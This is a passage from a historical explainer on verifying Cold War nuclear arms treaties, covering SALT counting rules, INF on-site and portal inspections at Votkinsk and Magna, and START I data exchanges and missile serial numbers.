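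This was awkward for a government that had to persuade Congress it could catch cheating. In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, suggested that the two countries build an open satellite system solely to verify their agreements. Neither would have to reveal its secret satellites, and the United States could use the open system's pictures to challenge a violation it had discovered by covert means. The administration did not take up the idea.

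The secrecy can't have been aimed mainly at the other superpower, because both countries had been photographing each other for about a decade. The Soviet delegation itself remarked on 5 May 1972 that national means allowed each side to identify the other's current test ranges, according to negotiating statements published by the Federation of American Scientists. Neither country wanted to discuss the photography in front of its allies or its own public.

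The agreement to leave the wording vague almost broke down a few months before the signing. American negotiators planned to enter a statement in the record that neither side need change how it was using national technical means, and the Soviet delegation had agreed to stay silent. On 2 February 1972 the delegation said instead that it would reply that Article XII was sufficient without interpretation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an agreed statement that existing practices were legal, and the office of the defense secretary wanted a formal American one. The State Department, the CIA and the arms control agency preferred to say nothing. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, speculated that without a statement the Soviets might one day challenge the satellites, or American listening posts in other countries. The statements published with the Interim Agreement do not include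 one on existing practices.

The vague phrase was also useful because it covered ground stations, ships, aircraft and any sensor either side might build later. President Carter finally acknowledged the satellites publicly in October 1978, when he needed to defend SALT II.

### SALT II: counting by type

SALT II was meant to limit MIRVs without anyone looking inside a missile. It used counting rules, which assign an agreed number to something neither side can see directly. The treaty, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, contains several such rules.

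The main rule had two steps. If a country had flight-tested a type of missile even once with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as having MIRVs. If it had used a type of launcher to test or hold such a missile, every launcher of that type outside test ranges counted too, even if it held a single-warhead missile. Within the overall ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers, each side could have up to 820 ICBM launchers that counted in this way, 1,200 including submarine tubes, and 1,320 including both submarine tubes and bombers with long-range cruise missiles.

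Two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, show how the rule worked. Iklé, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1976), told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the fields had 180 launchers. All looked like launchers for the SS-19, a missile with up to six warheads, but some held the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs. American intelligence had no hard evidence of how many held each missile. The Soviet delegation said that more than half held missiles without MIRVs, and asked that the fields be treated as a special case.

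If the Soviet account was true, at most 89 of the 180 launchers held MIRVed missiles, but the 1979 treaty counted all 180. That would mean it counted at least 91 launchers without MIRVed missiles, or about 11 per cent of the Soviet allowance of 820. In June 1979 the Soviet Union declared 608 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs, which left it room for 212 more. If the 1976 mix had not changed and the treaty had counted only launchers that held MIRVed missiles, the total would have been at most 517, leaving room for at least 303.

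The same rule made a ceiling on warheads possible. SALT II forbade each side to deploy a missile with more re-entry vehicles than that type had carried in tests by 1 May 1979. For the SS-19 that was six, so the 180 launchers could hold at most 1,080 warheads. By the Soviet account, 89 of the missiles could hit six targets each and the other 91 could hit one each, for a total of at most 625. On those figures, the treaty overstated the Soviet force. This protected the United States, which was doing the counting, and disadvantaged the Soviet Union, which had put two kinds of missile into silos that looked alike.

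Each side also had a reason to test missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry, because this kept its agreed number down. The treaty therefore counted the manoeuvres of the device that aims and releases re-entry vehicles. A missile that made the manoeuvre for releasing an eleventh re-entry vehicle without releasing one would count as having released eleven.

The rule was weaker for missiles that had flown with more warheads than they normally carried. The United States had tested Minuteman III with seven re-entry vehicles but deployed it with no more than three, and promised in the treaty documents not to exceed that number. Its 550 declared launchers would carry 1,650 warheads at three per missile and 3,850 at seven. Soviet sensors could watch for new tests with more than three, but no satellite could confirm how many warheads the missiles in the silos carried.

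The treaty restricted where spare missiles could be kept instead of how many each side could have. Neither side could keep more than one missile for each silo at a launch site, or develop equipment for reloading silos quickly. The treaty did not limit missiles stored elsewhere, which Humphrey considered a serious gap. He estimated the Soviet stockpile of old ICBMs at more than 1,300.

### Making aircraft look different

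Bombers could not follow quite the same rule, because the Soviet Union had built tankers and anti-submarine aircraft on bomber airframes. SALT II required "functionally related observable differences" between these aircraft and the bombers, meaning features visible to national technical means that show whether an aircraft can do a particular job. Removing a bomb bay would have qualified, unlike changing the tail number. The Soviet Union had six months from the treaty's entry into force to give such differences to 31 Myasishchev tankers that looked like bombers, but SALT II never entered into force.

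Heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted against the limit of 1,320, so they also had to be recognisable. For bombers already in service, such as the American B-52, any difference visible from outside was enough, whether or not it affected what the aircraft could carry. Similarly, new or heavily rebuilt launchers for MIRVed missiles had to look different from launchers for other missiles.

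All this depended on the difference being visible. The Soviet Backfire bomber was a hard case because the two sides disagreed over whether it could reach the United States, which depended partly on refuelling in flight. No feature of the airframe could settle that, so Leonid Brezhnev gave Carter a written assurance that the Soviet Union would not give it intercontinental range. He also confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year.

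### The five per cent rule

The limits on missile size grew out of a failure in SALT I. The 1972 agreement barred either side from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation refused to define "heavy". The United States declared on its own that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one as heavy. The Soviet Union then replaced many SS-11s, with a volume of 69 cubic metres, with SS-19s of about 100 cubic metres. The new missile broke only the American definition, even according to the Heritage Foundation's critical account, *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), which is also the source of these figures.

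Satellites could measure silos, and SALT I allowed silo dimensions to grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The two sides had not made clear whether that applied to one dimension or both. A silo is roughly a cylinder, with volume πd²h/4, so a 15 per cent increase in depth h adds 15 per cent to the volume, the same increase in diameter d adds 32 per cent, and both together add 52 per cent. SALT II settled this by capping the increase in volume at 32 per cent. American intelligence never found that the Soviet Union had enlarged the SS-19's silos beyond the SALT I limit, so the rule held, but it did not stop the missile inside from growing by about 45 per cent.

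SALT II therefore limited the missiles themselves. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM. An ICBM counted as a new type if it differed from existing ones in its number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than five per cent in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is the weight of everything the missile delivers, including re-entry vehicles, the device that releases them, and decoys. A missile now counted as heavy if it weighed more than the heaviest light missile already deployed, the SS-19. The treaty did not state that weight in kilograms.

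Humphrey argued that nobody could verify a five per cent change, because American uncertainty about the volume of existing Soviet ICBMs was reportedly around ten per cent. He was wrong to think the treaty limited volume, and his objection is weaker for length and diameter, which it does limit. If analysts were about three per cent out on both, their estimate of volume would be about ten per cent out, but they might still notice a missile that was six per cent longer. His objection is much stronger for launch-weight. Most of a missile's weight is propellant, so weight follows volume closely, and a ten per cent error is twice the allowance.

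Comparing two missiles is easier than measuring one, since a radar that slightly overestimates length will do so for both. That would have helped the United States, although some of the best information on weight came from telemetry, which the Soviet Union was increasingly encrypting. The United States could probably have detected another missile like the SS-19 but not proved a six per cent increase in weight. Under the standard of adequate verification, this was tolerable, since an increase that small would not have changed the military balance. Humphrey cared about what happened after detection. The SS-19 first flew in early 1973, and by his account American intelligence was not confident enough of its size to raise it with Moscow until early 1975.

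### Were the satellites enough?

Supporters of SALT II thought the United States could verify the treaty with its own technical means. Scientific American's *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement*, published in February 1979, described those means as "ample" to detect any attempt to gain a significant military advantage. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman, two Ohio State University researchers, gave the fullest version of the argument in the paper *SALT II*. They accepted that satellites were best at checking numbers, and relied on radars, infrared sensors and telemetry to assess the quality of missiles. They argued that because these systems overlapped, a method of evading one might not work against another. They also argued that a suspicious picture was enough to demand an explanation, even if it did not prove a violation.

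They also calculated the odds of hiding a new weapon, which has to pass through development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only an even chance of noticing each stage, the Soviet Union's chance of hiding all four would be 0.5⁴, or about six per cent. They thought the real odds of detection were much better. But the calculation assumes that the stages are independent, and a government that had learned to hide one might well be able to hide the next. Extra copies of an existing missile would also need no development or testing, so at the same even odds, the chance of hiding their production and deployment would be 25 per cent.

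The critics objected less to the counting of silos than their language suggests. In 1973 American satellites found about 150 new silos of an unfamiliar design in Soviet missile fields. Moscow said they were launch control centres, and Washington accepted this in early 1977. The Heritage Foundation remained suspicious, but it thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to have risked installing 150 illegal missiles, because a programme of that size could not escape detection. Humphrey, however, claimed that American intelligence had undercounted both ICBMs and submarine missiles during SALT I, and blamed this mostly on bad analysis. His other complaints were about what had changed since 1972. Soviet spies had compromised two satellite systems, the United States had lost its Iranian listening posts, and SALT II required harder measurements than SALT I had. The Carter administration conceded in a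 February 1978 report that some cheating might go undetected, but said it would not be enough to alter the nuclear balance before the United States could respond.

Declassified files show that the officials running the satellites shared some of the critics' doubts. In 1970 an NRO officer noted the need to "temper the optimism" that all parties in Washington showed about its systems, and another complained that other agencies were speaking for the NRO about what it could verify. The public debate also rested on poor information. Milburn and Watman dated the first Rhyolite satellite, which intercepted telemetry, to 1978, while The Space Review gives June 1970. The NRO's private caution was mostly about mobile missiles, disguised defences and the number of satellites it could afford. In April 1972 it completed a study that simulated missions through 1975, assuming no launches beyond those planned.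 The study found that coverage of targets unrelated to the agreements might suffer in some circumstances.

In the 1980s the system failed in ways consistent with these doubts. American intelligence was slow to find the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the five per cent rule led to a dispute over the SS-25, which Moscow presented as a modernised version of an old missile, the SS-13. Moscow had already named another missile as its one permitted new type, so the Reagan administration called the SS-25 an illegal second one. Satellites could not settle the argument, because it depended on the throw-weight of the SS-13, a 1960s missile for which the two sides had never agreed a figure.

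## Sending inspectors into bases and factories: the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned every ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and satellites alone could not have checked such a ban. The silos that SALT limited stayed in one place, but the Soviet SS-20 travelled on the truck that launched it. Both sides also had many more missiles than launchers, so even a perfect count of launchers would have missed the spare missiles in storage. In June 1988 the Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers, and the United States 846 missiles and 289 launchers.

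Ten hidden missiles would hardly have mattered under SALT II's ceilings, but under the INF Treaty's ban even one was a violation. This made the monitors' job easier, because a single sighting was enough to show a violation and nobody had to keep a running total. But somebody had to confirm that each declared missile had been destroyed and that factories were not making more.

### A new agency

On 15 January 1988, five weeks after signing the treaty, President Reagan ordered the Defense Department to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA). The agency's official history, Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), gives the fullest account of its work. Harahan was the agency's historian and the Pentagon reviewed his text, so he may understate the quarrels, but he could interview the inspectors while their memories were fresh.

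The planners had considered giving the job to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but it had only 188 employees. The first 40 or so OSIA staff started work on 8 February in borrowed offices in Washington. Their director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, spoke Russian and had been an attaché in Moscow. OSIA also had to escort Soviet inspectors at American sites, and one of Lajoie's deputies, nominated by the Federal Bureau of Investigation, handled counterintelligence. Lajoie told reporters that escorts would accompany the Soviets everywhere "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". In the spring OSIA rehearsed inspections at all 31 American sites, with its own staff playing the Soviet teams and speaking Russian.

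The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Moscow ran most of the Soviet inspections and escorts, and exchanged the treaty's official messages with a centre of the same name in Washington. General Vladimir Medvedev, who headed the Moscow centre, described his inspectors as mainly senior missile officers with an average age of a little over 40.

The treaty provided for five kinds of inspection. The rules in the table come from Harahan and the inspection protocol published by the Federation of American Scientists.

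| Inspection | Largest team | Notice | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 16 hours before landing; site named at least 4 hours after landing | Each declared site once, in July and August 1988 |
| Elimination | 20 | 72 hours before landing | Whenever the other side destroyed missiles or equipment |
| Close-out | 10 | As for baseline | Each site once, within 60 days of the report that it had closed |
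| Short-notice | 10 | As for baseline | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and 10 a year for five |
| Portal monitoring | 30, living at the site | None | Round the clock at one plant, for up to 13 years |

### Baseline inspections

During the baseline inspections, each side visited the other's declared sites and counted the items there to check the exchanged data. The Soviet Union had declared 5,439 treaty-limited items at 130 sites, and the United States 2,332 at 31.

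Inspectors could enter any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. They could measure a missile but only look at it from the outside. If the host said a container held a banned missile, they measured the container to make sure it could not hold two. If the host said a large container held no such missile, they could weigh the container or look inside. They could not take photographs themselves, but on request an escort took them with the inspectors' camera, which produced two instant prints, one for each side.

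Measurements were useful only if inspectors knew the dimensions of a genuine SS-20. Each side therefore sent one team to measure samples of the other's equipment. The American team, under Commander John Williams of the US Navy, went to six Soviet elimination sites and picked one missile, one launcher and one piece of support equipment at random for each type. Its figures became the standard for all later American teams, so they did not have to rely on the dimensions the Soviet Union had declared.

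By 29 August the Americans had made 114 baseline inspections covering 129 sites, every Soviet site except the Votkinsk factory, where other American inspectors were already in place. The Soviets had made 31. Together they recorded 7,681 of the 7,771 declared items. The Soviet Union had started destroying missiles in July, which may explain part of the difference. These 145 inspections were about a sixth of the 850 that Glaser gives for the whole treaty.

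### Elimination and close-out

Neither side could destroy a missile, launcher or piece of support equipment unless the other's inspectors were present. The host announced each round of destruction 30 days ahead. The inspectors checked the number and type of items against the announcement and then watched the work. American crews fired Pershing rocket motors on test stands, crushed the empty casings, and cut up cruise missiles. Soviet crews blew up SS-20s at the Kapustin Yar test range and cut up their launch vehicles at Sarny. In the treaty's first six months, each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them. The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s, and the United States launched none.

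The timetable was based on warheads as well as missiles. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an American Pershing II only one, so destroying the two types at the same rate would have left the Soviet Union with more warheads until the last day. By the start of the 29th month, each side's deployed launchers were limited to the number that could carry missiles with a total of 171 warheads. For the Soviet Union, that meant 57 SS-20s.

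After a base or storage site had stopped all work on the banned missiles, inspectors carried out a close-out inspection to confirm that the missiles, their equipment and their special buildings were gone or out of use. Sixteen of these inspections took place during the baseline period, when both sides were already closing sites.

### A short-notice inspection, hour by hour

Short-notice inspections let each side return to a base, including one that had closed, to check that no banned missiles had come back. The protocol set the pace as follows, counting from the time the team landed:

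- 16 hours before landing: the inspecting side sends the names of its team and the time of arrival, but not the site.
- Hour 0: the team lands at Moscow, or at Ulan-Ude for sites in the eastern Soviet Union. Escorts examine its equipment and can impound anything that has no use in an inspection.
- Hour 4 at the earliest: the team leader names the site and gives its coordinates. The host now has nine hours to get the team there, by whatever route and transport it chooses.
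- Hour 13 at the latest: the team arrives. In a briefing of up to an hour, the host reports how many treaty-limited items are at the site and hands over a diagram showing where they are.
- Hours 14 to 38: the inspectors can split into groups of two or more, guard the exits, patrol the perimeter and search the buildings. No vehicle that could carry a banned item may leave until they have checked it. The host can agree to up to eight more hours.
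- Hours 38 to 42: the team leader writes a factual report, to which the host can add comments. Both sides sign it and keep a copy. If they cannot resolve a question about an object, they attach photographs.

A short-notice team had to leave the country within 24 hours of returning to the airport. Other teams could go straight on to another site.

In practice, inspections could be much quicker. On 1 July 1988 Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley led the first American team into the Soviet Union, for a baseline inspection with the same time limits. He landed in Moscow in the morning and chose Rechitsa, an SS-20 base in what is now Belarus. His team flew there, took a bus to the base, began work at 4:01 the next morning and finished in about eight hours.

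Soviet officials had at least 20 hours' warning that inspectors would visit some site, but the chosen base had no more than nine hours' warning. A crew could have driven a hidden missile away in that time, but it would have had to avoid American satellites. After the last eliminations in 1991, a picture of one missile on the road would have been evidence of a violation.

The quota also limited what the inspectors could find. If the Americans had picked 20 of the 130 declared sites at random each year, any one site would have had a 15 per cent chance of a visit in any year and about a 39 per cent chance over the first three years. They could do better by choosing sites where satellite images showed something odd.

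### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. The same plant was still assembling the SS-25, a truck-mounted missile that the treaty allowed because it could fly more than 5,500 kilometres. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar sealed canisters and railcars, so satellites could not show which missile was inside. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long, and American inspectors had to be able to detect that 20-centimetre difference inside a sealed canister.

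The first team started work there on 2 July 1988, led by Colonel Douglas Englund. The inspectors could not enter the plant, but they patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter and worked in shifts at the gate, where they could check every vehicle that left. At first they checked by eye and with tape measures, and later with sensors, cameras and traffic barriers.

Soviet officials had to declare any shipment big and heavy enough to be an SS-20 or its longest stage before it reached the gate. The inspectors could weigh and measure the vehicle, and let it go if it was too small or too light. If Soviet officials said a large vehicle held no missile of that size, they had to demonstrate this. If it did hold one, the inspectors could measure the canister and X-ray it. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also have a canister opened and look at the missile inside without removing it.

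The Americans could not check every missile by opening eight canisters a year, but the Soviets did not know which canisters they would choose. Hiding an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister therefore risked exposure at each opening.

The same confusion was possible at SS-25 bases, where inspectors could not open the canisters, so the protocol let them use radiation detectors. Plutonium gives off neutrons that pass through a canister wall. Because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, inspectors could tell the two apart from neutron readings without learning how the warheads worked. For the first three years, each side could also ask the other, up to six times a year, to display missiles like the SS-25. Within six hours of a request, the host had to open the garage roofs, move the missiles and launchers out, and leave them in view of satellites for up to six hours.

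Most of the inspectors at the gate were contractors rather than government officials. Hughes Technical Services, an American company with an initial contract of $1.8 million, supplied up to 23 of the 30, and OSIA supplied the commander, his deputy and a few treaty specialists. The inspectors lived in a compound of about two and a half acres in front of the plant. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who worked there from 1991, wrote that they had to ask 24 hours in advance to leave, that the Russians often refused, and that an escort always came along.

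### The X-ray dispute

The worst quarrel of the early years was over CargoScan, the X-ray machine. The United States considered its monitoring incomplete without one, but the machine was not ready until January 1990, about 18 months after the inspectors arrived. In late February Soviet officials raised concerns about radiation safety, the storage of the magnetic tapes and the joint operating procedures. The American commander replied that the treaty and a memorandum signed in December had already settled these points.

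On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The Americans wanted to X-ray it and the Soviets refused, so it stood in a shed in the American compound, under constant watch, while the two governments argued. On 9 March Soviet officials announced that they were moving the railcar out. The American commander protested and had the canister opened, as the treaty entitled him to do. Two more missile railcars left that day after a manual inspection but without an X-ray.

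Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Delegations from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the equipment and procedures, and by the end of the month the X-ray machine was in use. The other checks had provided some control in the meantime, but if the dispute had continued, the Americans would have used up their eight openings and then had to rely on measuring the outside of canisters that looked alike.

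### Magna, Utah

The Soviet Union received the same right and stationed officers at the gate of Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, near Salt Lake City, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. This post was less useful to the Soviet Union than Votkinsk was to the United States because the plant, though still operating, had stopped making those motors in June 1987, before the treaty was signed.

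Colonel Anatoly Samarin and 21 other inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988. Each week 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the 185-acre fenced area. The inspectors watched the exits and walked the two-mile fence, and the Americans had to declare any vehicle large enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II. The inspectors then used a tape and a fixed rod to check whether the cargo was longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. The Soviet Union chose not to install an X-ray machine.

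Both governments knew that whatever they did at one gate could be repeated at the other. Englund and Colonel George Connell, who took turns commanding the team at Votkinsk, often flew to Magna between tours in Russia to learn first-hand how the inspections and escorts were going there. The surroundings at the two sites differed, however. In Utah the Soviet inspectors moved into apartments built for $1.6 million, with a swimming pool and a tennis court, and gave talks to local clubs.

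### From resident inspectors to a 48-hour notice

The INF Treaty's inspection rights ended in 2001, and so did the monitoring at Magna. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk because START I also provided for continuous monitoring, under rules set out in the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. They were now counting new long-range missiles as well as looking for banned ones. They left when START I expired in December 2009.

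New START did not bring back the inspectors at the factory gate. Instead, each side had to notify the other at least 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory. Satellite analysts therefore knew when to look, but nobody measured the canister at the gate. Disguised SS-20s were a much less urgent concern by then, since the Soviet Union had destroyed the last of its SS-20s 18 years earlier.

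### Results

The two sides had destroyed all 2,692 declared missiles by May 1991, before the three-year deadline of 1 June. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846, including 654 SS-20s. The United States destroyed 846: 443 cruise missiles, 234 Pershing IIs and 169 older Pershing IAs.

Planners had expected the American side of this work to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year, about 0.04 per cent of the 1987 defence budget of $293 billion. Transport was a large part of the effort, and OSIA used the Air Force rather than lease airliners for more than $50 million a year. During the baseline period nearly all of its 120 staff were inspecting, escorting or working at its field offices, and at times fewer than 15 remained in Washington.

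Much of the argument took place before any inspector travelled. In the spring of 1988 the two sides settled more than 100 practical questions in three week-long meetings, from aircraft call signs to the inspectors' notebooks. The Senate delayed its final debate until the two governments had clarified nine points of interpretation in writing, including which parts of each missile counted as the smallest items inspectors could look for.

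Most disagreements at the sites were minor. At an air base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors found American cruise missile canisters that were 20 inches (51 centimetres) shorter than those in the official photographs, and asked whether the United States had an undeclared model. The escorts explained the difference, and the inspectors noted it in their report without alleging a violation. Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd, who led the escorts, told Harahan that the Soviets "simply asked what I considered to be very logical questions".

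### Undeclared sites

The baseline inspections confirmed that the declared missiles were where the Soviet Union had said they were, but could not rule out undeclared ones. Inspectors could visit only the sites listed in the data exchange, within the boundaries drawn there, and Lajoie said that INF was "not an anytime/anywhere regime". If the Soviet Union had put SS-20s in an unlisted warehouse before July 1988, inspectors would have had no right to go there. The monitors at Votkinsk would not have detected those missiles either, because they had already left the factory. The monitors could catch new SS-20s leaving Votkinsk, but not any made on a second assembly line elsewhere.

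The ban reduced the value of a hidden stockpile. The treaty prohibited test flights as well as the missiles, and after three years neither side could have launchers, special buildings or support equipment for them, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *INF Treaty Text*. A hidden force would have grown old without tests, and its crews could have trained only in secret. This made a large hidden force unlikely, but it did not rule out a few hidden missiles. American officials accepted that risk in 1987, when they dropped their demand to inspect any site they chose.

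The INF Treaty required the destruction of missiles and launchers, but each side could keep the nuclear warheads and adapt them for weapons the treaty did not cover, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. Inspectors did not track the warheads, so their inspections could not show how many the Soviet Union had.

The ban had no end date, but the inspections stopped after 13 years. The United States therefore had no right to send inspectors when it later accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile. That dispute ended the treaty in August 2019.

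## Declaring and tagging each missile: START I data exchanges and unique identifiers

START I was harder to verify than the INF Treaty, under which a single sighting of a banned missile proved a violation. START I let both sides keep hundreds of long-range missiles, so a missile on the road was probably legal, and monitors had to find out how many there were in total. The treaty text, published as the US State Department's *START Treaty*, allowed each side 6,000 warheads, of which mobile ICBMs could carry no more than 1,100.

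Satellites could still count silos and submarine tubes, but about 240 of the Soviet Union's 1,373 ICBMs were mobile at the start of 1990, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study for the US Congress. As under the INF Treaty, monitors had to track the spare missiles in storage as well as those on launchers.

Under START I, each government declared what weapons it had, reported every change, and put a permanent serial number, called a unique identifier, on each mobile missile. The other side could compare these records with each other, with satellite pictures and with what its inspectors found. The Office of Technology Assessment thought declarations made deception harder, because a cheating government would have to keep every false entry consistent with all its earlier declarations and with whatever the other side could observe.

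### The opening inventory

Before signing the treaty in July 1991, the two sides exchanged a data base called the Memorandum of Understanding. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, it had four sections and ten annexes. Each side declared:

- the number, type and location of its long-range missiles, launchers and heavy bombers;
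- the related bases, factories and depots, the garages for mobile launchers, and the support equipment;
- the technical characteristics of each type of missile;
- site diagrams of its facilities and photographs of its equipment.

Each side gave the coordinates of these places to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres, so two neighbouring sites could have the same coordinates. If they also looked alike, the other side could ask how to tell them apart, and the owner had 15 days to answer.

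The diagrams also led to questions. The US State Department's *Supplemental Documents* record one about Bershet', a base for Russian missile trains. Its diagram left out some rail spurs north of the entrance. The United States dropped the matter on the understanding that nobody would use the spurs to base, store or maintain the equipment declared there.

Each side updated its figures when the treaty entered into force in December 1994, and again every six months. The first six-month period began on 1 January 1995, and new figures were due within 30 days of the end of each period. By 1 February each year, they also exchanged forecasts of their deployed forces at the end of that year. The forecasts were not binding, but if one side departed from its forecast without explanation, the other had reason to ask why.

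### Messages between the updates

Between updates, each side reported changes by sending notifications through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which already handled the INF Treaty's messages. The US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications* sets out the contents and deadline for each kind of notification.

Each side generally had five days to report any change in its declared data. It had to give the number and type of the items, the place and the date, and the unique identifier of any mobile missile. One message was enough if an event affected several categories of data. Movements had shorter deadlines. For example, when a bomber had spent more than 24 hours at another base, its owner had eight hours to report its location and its home base.

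The messages were meant to help each side interpret what its own sensors detected and prepare its inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*. An analyst who counted more bombers than expected at an airfield could look for a message that explained the difference. Other messages covered events that satellites might miss. SALT had let both sides keep working on submarines under roofs. Under START I, if a shipyard converted a submarine's missile tubes in a covered hall, the country that owned it had to report the submarine's departure within 24 hours.

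American bases used numbered forms for these reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Administrative Tools*, a set of US Air Force instructions, explains that many forms had a space for a serial number that the treaty did not require. The Air Force used these numbers in its own database, and a central office removed them before sending the messages on, so the United States kept more detailed records than it shared with Moscow.

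### From tamper-proof tags to a serial number

Tagging missiles was an older and more ambitious idea. In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, Fetter and Garwin (1989) proposed making exactly as many tags as the treaty allowed weapons and fixing one to each. This would turn a limit on numbers into a ban on untagged weapons. A single untagged missile would prove a violation, so inspectors would not need to count the whole force. They estimated that searching one per cent of a deployment area four times a year would give an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one of 100 untagged missiles within two years, even if inspectors spotted only a fifth of the missiles in the area they searched.

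Tagging would work only if nobody could copy a tag or move it to another weapon. Fetter and Garwin gave the example of a tag on a tank's fender, which a cheat could unbolt and reuse to move one tank after another into hiding. Missiles were harder to tag than tanks, because a permanent tag might disturb the airflow in flight. Tagging the canister would avoid that problem, but the same canister could then carry several illegal missiles to a hidden site, returning empty after each trip.

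American laboratories spent about $30 million over six years looking for a tag that a determined cheat could not defeat. Fuller (2006), who managed part of the work at the Department of Energy, describes it in *US START TID Development Program*. Sandia National Laboratories developed a tag for first-stage rocket motors in the mid-1980s, and another laboratory defeated it in 1988–89 in a test for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The department then had one laboratory develop each method and another try to defeat it. The designers assumed that the Soviet Union would know exactly how the tag worked and have an unlimited budget for cheating.

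Most of the ideas relied on random detail that would be very hard to copy. Researchers tried plastic casts of a surface examined under an electron microscope, the electrical behaviour of steel wool, and battery-powered electronic tags. Two methods passed. One, the reflective particle tag, was a patch of tiny reflective flakes whose pattern a camera could record. The other used ultrasound to read the structure of the missile's own skin, so nothing had to be attached. The Defense Department built multiple units of both systems and began training inspectors to use them.

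In the last stage of the talks, the negotiators settled on numbers that the missile's owner would supply and apply itself, instead of either option. Fuller did not know why the United States made this decision. He thought it plausible that one or both governments found the tags too complicated or too intrusive, or that the decision was a matter of political convenience. The Office of Technology Assessment had reported in December 1990 that some American officials still had doubts about counterfeiting, transfer and practicality.

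The simpler choice, serial numbers, also had practical advantages. Inspectors could read them without special equipment, and neither government had to let the other attach a device to its missiles. The main disadvantage was that each government made its own numbers and so could also copy them.

### Where the numbers went

The rules are in an annex to the treaty's inspection protocol, the US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*. A unique identifier was a production number of letters and digits that the owner never reused. Every ICBM of a type built for mobile launchers carried one, including the American Peacekeeper, although the United States kept it in silos.

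Missiles that already existed when the two sides signed the treaty had their identifying number on the canister. Missiles that left the factory later had one number on the canister and another on the first stage, the large motor at the bottom, and the owner had to report the two numbers as a pair. Missiles that travelled in stages or without a canister had a number only on the first stage.

Inspectors could read the missiles' identifying numbers during most kinds of inspection, and the monitors living at the Votkinsk factory could read them at the gate. An escort showed them where to look. If a number was out of sight, the owner had to repeat it in a visible place. Inspectors could not open a canister just to check the number on the first stage. They could read it only if it was visible from outside or when crews removed the missile to destroy it.

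The annex did not allow the owner to change the numbers on new missiles. Otherwise the owner could have explained away a number that inspectors found in the wrong place, and records from different years might no longer have referred to the same missile.

### One missile from factory to destruction

Suppose a new truck-mounted missile leaves Votkinsk in 1996 with the number C-417 on its canister and S-417 on its first stage (both invented). The table lists, in order, the messages and readings that the protocol and the annex provided for such a missile. The last column lists what satellites could have seen, though they would not have caught every movement.

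| Event | Message to the United States | Reading of the number | What satellites could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the factory | Number given to the monitors before it passes the gate, then a notification within 5 days | Monitors read C-417 | Railcar leaving the plant |
| Arrives at a storage depot | Within 48 hours of arrival: both sites, dates, means of transport, number | Inspectors can read C-417 at the depot | Shipment on its way |
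| Goes onto a launcher at a base | Within 5 days: the change from spare to deployed, with the number | Inspectors can read C-417 at the base | Launchers and garages |
| Leaves on exercise with other launchers | Within 18 hours of the start and 8 hours of the end, listing launchers still away | Inspectors can read C-417 after the exercise | Launchers leaving and returning |
| Moves to another base | At least 24 hours before departure; within 48 hours of arrival, with the number and positions on the way | Inspectors can read C-417 at the new base | Launcher on the road |
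| Goes for destruction | At least 30 days before: number, place and method | Inspectors read C-417, then S-417 when the missile leaves its canister | Work at the destruction site |

As under the INF Treaty, the United States could also ask Russia to display launchers in the open for American satellites to see. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* puts the limit at seven requests a year. Russia had 12 hours to prepare and could cancel only for reasons beyond its control.

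Every six months, the updated data base gave the number of missiles of each type at each site, but not their serial numbers. Each side had separately listed the serial numbers of its existing missiles within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the other side added new ones from the notifications. American analysts could therefore compare the two records. If the data base showed 27 missiles at a base, their list should have had 27 serial numbers for that base.

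When a missile moved between bases, its owner had up to 25 days to complete the journey. Afterward, the owner had to report at least one position for every four days the missile had spent outside its usual area. Because the positions came only after the journey, they could not be used to attack the missile on the road. But analysts could check their old satellite pictures to see whether a launcher they had seen was the one in the report. Fetter and Garwin had proposed an electronic tag that would record its own movements for the same purpose.

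### Where an extra missile would show up

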